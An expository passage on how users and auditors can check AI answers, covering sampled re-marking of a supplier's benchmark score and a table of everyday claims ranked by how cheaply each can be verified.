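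Interactive proofs can support the 95% figure itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can check a supplier's claim about average performance without marking a whole test. In the simplest version, the auditor picks the questions at random, the supplier reports which answers were right, and the auditor re-marks a small random sample. Suppose the auditor picks 2,500 questions and the supplier reports a score of 95% when the true score is 93%. The supplier must have falsified at least 2% of the marks, so an auditor who re-marks 150 answers has about a 95% chance of finding a false mark. This method proves general reliability and requires little marking, but it doesn't show whether any single output is correct.

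### Which everyday claims allow a cheap check

Few questions people ask chatbots are about matrices, but many everyday answers have parts that users can check in a similar way.

| Claim | Cheap check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This sudoku solution is correct | Look at each row, column and box, and the printed digits | Nothing |
| The invoice comes to €312 | Add up the items | Whether the items belong on it |
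| The schedule has no conflicts | Compare the sessions with the records | Whether the records are right |
| This 400 km delivery route is the shortest | Add up the distances | Whether a shorter route exists |
| The metformin limit at a GFR of 38 is 1,000 mg | Read the row in the table | Whether the table and the GFR are right |
| It will rain on Saturday | None before Saturday | Whether it will rain |

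A user can check an answer completely only when everything that makes it right is on the page, as with the sudoku. The invoice, schedule and dose depend on records, so the user has to trust whoever keeps them, as with a cited source. The claim about the route is hard to check because it covers every possible route, and nobody knows of a short certificate that would always be available for such claims.

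A forecast has no certificate because what would make it true hasn't happened yet. Someone could check a weather service's pressure readings and calculations and find no mistake, but the rain it forecast for Saturday might still not come. If the service gives only a 70% chance of rain, Saturday's weather won't show whether 70% was the right figure. A user can judge such a forecast by the service's calibration over many earlier days, which is a measure of general reliability. Zhang and colleagues likewise exclude matters of taste and contested judgements, where there may be no agreed fact to check.

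Many answers mix claims that the user can check right away with claims that can't be checked yet. A chatbot that plans a trip might say that a train connects with a ferry, that the tickets cost €90 and that the children will enjoy the museum. The user can look up the first two in a few minutes, but won't know about the third until the family visits. Similarly, if the pharmacist's system gives a dose and adds that the patient will tolerate the drug well, the pharmacist will have to wait to see whether the patient does.
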